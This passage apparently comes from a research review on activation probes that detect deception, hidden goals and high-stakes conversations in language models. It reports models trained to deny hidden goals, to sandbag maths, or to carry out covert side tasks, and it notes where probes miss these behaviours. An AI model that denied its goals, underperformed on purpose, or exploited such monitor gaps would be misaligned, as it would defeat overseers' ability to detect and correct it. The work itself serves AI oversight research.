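If deception takes several forms in a model's states, a probe trained on generic instructions may miss some of them. Natarajan and colleagues tested this in Gemma 2 9B. They wrote prompts for 16 kinds of deception, including bluffing, concealment and white lies, and trained a separate probe for each. They tested the probes on ten datasets.

The probe trained on the generic prompts had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single replacement reached 0.721, and choosing the best of the 16 specialised probes for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. That last figure is optimistic because the choice relies on the test results. But when the researchers chose the best probe on half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. Part of the gain should therefore remain in practice.

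A monitor's builder would have to choose a probe before seeing any results. In a test on synthetic data with known kinds of deception, the probe matched to each kind beat the generic probe in 12 of 16 cases but was among the three best in only 8. Specialisation seems to help, though many of the probes overlap.

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that deception probes detect intent rather than content. Across 2,000 probes, the choice of system prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, while the choice of facts in the replies explained only 2.5%. The subject of the statements therefore matters little, but the comparison doesn't isolate intent, because prompts for different kinds of deception also differ in wording and subject matter.

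One of the researchers' examples points to a different problem, which resembles the compliance confound. The prompt tells the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation. When an airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems before two crashes, the model truthfully admits that the company did. The generic probe flags the admission as deceptive, but the probe for overt lies does not. The researchers suggest that the generic probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

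Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared lies a model tells on instruction with lies it tells because a scenario gives it a reason. The second kind, spontaneous deception, is closer to what a monitor would need to catch. In Llama 3.1 70B, probes trained on spontaneous deception transferred to instructed deception with an AUROC of 0.999. The best result for probes trained on instructed deception and tested on spontaneous deception was 0.918. Both results are strong, and the directions for the two settings had cosine similarities of 0.44 to 0.52, compared with 0.011 by chance.

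The spontaneous data also help check whether the probe responds to topic. If some scenarios produced more lies than others, a probe could learn to recognise those scenarios before the model replied. The probe reached only 0.604 at the last token of the prompt, compared with 0.981 on the tokens of the reply, so most of the signal appeared during the reply. A probe could still be detecting that the reply contradicts the true fact stated in the prompt.

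Luikham found that probes trained on instructed deception transferred well when used only to detect whether a response was deceptive. When used to separate fabrication, omission and honesty, they correctly identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of omissions. The study covers one model, and another model wrote its scenarios.

### The same denial from two models

A stronger test would use a lie that can't be identified from its text. Cooney and colleagues built such a test by training 13 versions of two Qwen models to follow a hidden rule and deny it when asked. The versions included some with a belief about the user's gender, some that invented citations, and some that underperformed on mathematics. The researchers kept only examples in which the model's written reasoning showed the relevant belief.

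Most detectors that had worked on prompted lies did much worse here. The median AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.75 for a probe built like the main one from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, and from 0.87 to 0.75 for the "Did you lie?" probe. Another language model that read the reasoning did better, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected the examples by inspecting the same reasoning.

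Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results on seven of these trained models. They first assembled 163,016 transcripts labelled for knowing falsehoods. Most of the transcripts end with a follow-up such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a reply of "Yes" or "No". Both the earlier answer and the reply about it can be true or false, so "Yes" is honest in some examples and a lie in others. The researchers also balanced the labels and controlled for length.

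At test time, the researchers put each reply into the model's mouth in turn and compared the probe's scores. For the question "Did you respond truthfully?", the contrast is

$$c = f(C, \text{Yes}) - f(C, \text{No})$$

Here $C$ is the conversation so far, and $f$ is higher when the probe detects a falsehood. A high contrast suggests that the earlier answer was a lie. The topic's effect cancels, as in the crossed design, but this method needs no matched conversations.

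The researchers tested eight models with hidden goals, asking each about its own goal and about goals it didn't have. Their most flexible probe, a small transformer that reads several tokens and layers, separated false denials from honest ones with AUROCs of 90.4% to 99.7% on five models. It reached 81% and 83% on the two models with a belief about the user's gender, and 63% on the one trained to underperform at mathematics.

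Questions about a model's own goal differ in topic from questions about other goals, so topic might still contribute to these scores. Two further comparisons make it unlikely that topic explains most of the result. In the first, two models both deny having a particular goal, but only one has it. With the reasoning removed, their transcripts have the same form, and the probe separated them with an AUROC of 99.5%.

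The other comparison keeps the model and the question the same. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer enterprise customers towards Bird Labs, a fictional cloud provider, and to behave normally with free users. The probe caught 94% of the false denials given to enterprise customers, at a false positive rate of 2%, but flagged only 2% of the denials given to free users. If it had only recognised questions about Bird Labs, it should have flagged the denials to free users too. They suggest that the model, in its free-tier role, doesn't "believe" it has the goal.

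They explain the 63% AUROC for mathematics in a similar way, suggesting that the model may not represent its habit of underperforming when someone merely asks about it. Adding an example of the behaviour to the conversation raised the AUROC to 93%, which supports this explanation. But the researchers had kept only denials that a monitor reading the model's reasoning had flagged as lies, so either the reasoning misrepresented what the model believed or the probe missed the belief. In both cases, the probe would often pass a model that underperforms on purpose.

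The contrary evidence also includes lies that researchers had not trained into the model. Models developed in China sometimes answer politically sensitive questions falsely and sometimes truthfully. On all but the smallest of six such models, all four kinds of probe separated the false answers from the true ones with AUROCs of at least 98%. The researchers used only answers that a judge model rated as clearly truthful or clearly deceptive, which makes the task easier than judging every answer. Even so, this is strong evidence that probes can detect real falsehoods in text that isn't about deception.

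The probes also did well on software agents that the researchers had told to carry out a hidden side task. On one collection of such tasks, the best probe reached 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. It is harder to tell from these scores whether the probes responded to deception or to topic, because the steps of a side task usually differ in subject matter from the main task.

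For the models with hidden goals, Hollinsworth and colleagues also compared the probabilities the model gave to an admission and a denial in reply to the follow-up question. This comparison had a median AUROC of 91.3%, and the probe had 90.8%. Both measures were informative, but on these models the trained probe was no better than the model's own output probabilities.

Hollinsworth and colleagues improved on the earlier results by using more varied data, larger probes and a contrast that cancels out context. Their experiments show that the earlier probes' failures weren't caused by an inherent limit of reading internal states, though they don't show how much each change contributed on the hidden-goal models.

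### When the situation is the proper target

For some monitors, responding to the topic isn't a flaw. TopicScope is meant to label what a conversation is about. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, similarly aim to find conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences, such as those about medical treatment or investments. Whether the model is honest or correct doesn't affect the label.

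Probes trained on Llama 3.3 70B with synthetic conversations detected high-stakes conversations in six other datasets, including medical notes and mental health discussions, with a mean AUROC above 0.91. They performed about as well as medium-sized language models used as monitors, with roughly a millionth of the compute. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language model.

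Even here, a probe can respond to a cue instead of its target. The probe flagged a user who had collected a food delivery through the emergency exit and wondered whether this was wrong. Removing the word "emergency" changed the probe's classification. McKenzie and colleagues had already filtered out training examples that relied heavily on single words, but the filter didn't remove every shortcut.

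A conversation flagged by this probe would normally go to a second monitor that uses more compute. False alarms then take extra computing time but don't affect the user, and McKenzie and colleagues suggest accepting false positive rates of 20% to 40% for this purpose. A deception monitor would need a much lower rate if its alarms were used to block answers or accuse a model of lying.

### What a pass licenses

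How much a pass should reassure anyone depends on how often the monitor misses its target. If $r$ is the share of target cases that it catches and $q$ is its false positive rate, a pass changes the odds that the target is present as follows:

$$\text{odds after a pass} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{1-r}{1-q}$$

The table applies this formula to published figures, starting from a 50% chance that the target is present:

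| Monitor | Target | $r$ | $q$ | Chance of the target after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes probe, McKenzie and colleagues | A high-stakes conversation | 43% | 1% | 37% |
| Goldowsky-Dill probe with the corrected threshold | Deception | 73.2% | 1% | 21% |
| Bird Labs model, enterprise customers | The hidden goal | 94% | 2% | 6% |
| Bird Labs model, free users | The hidden goal | 2% | 2% | 50% |

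These figures hold only for data like that used in each test. If the high-stakes probe does not flag a conversation at its strict setting, that is weak evidence that the conversation is harmless. It gives no information about whether the answer is true or the model is honest, because the probe is not designed to detect either.

When a deception probe trained on instructions does not flag a response, that result is somewhat stronger evidence of honesty if the possible lie resembles the ones researchers tested the probe on. If the probe mainly responds to role-play or mentions of deception, the lack of a flag may mean only that the text contains neither, which is no reason to believe a model that says it doesn't know the user's gender.

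When a probe for knowing falsehoods passes a statement, that can be good evidence that the model doesn't represent the statement as false in the current context. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a *weak hope*, that lie detectors will contribute to a wider audit, from a *strong hope*, that they will support claims such as a 95% probability that a model doesn't believe it has a certain goal. The enterprise result would support a probability of about 94%, but only for an auditor who knew which goal to ask about and asked as an enterprise customer. An auditor who asked as a free user would learn nothing from the pass. On this evidence, the weak hope looks reasonable, but the strong hope still looks out of reach.
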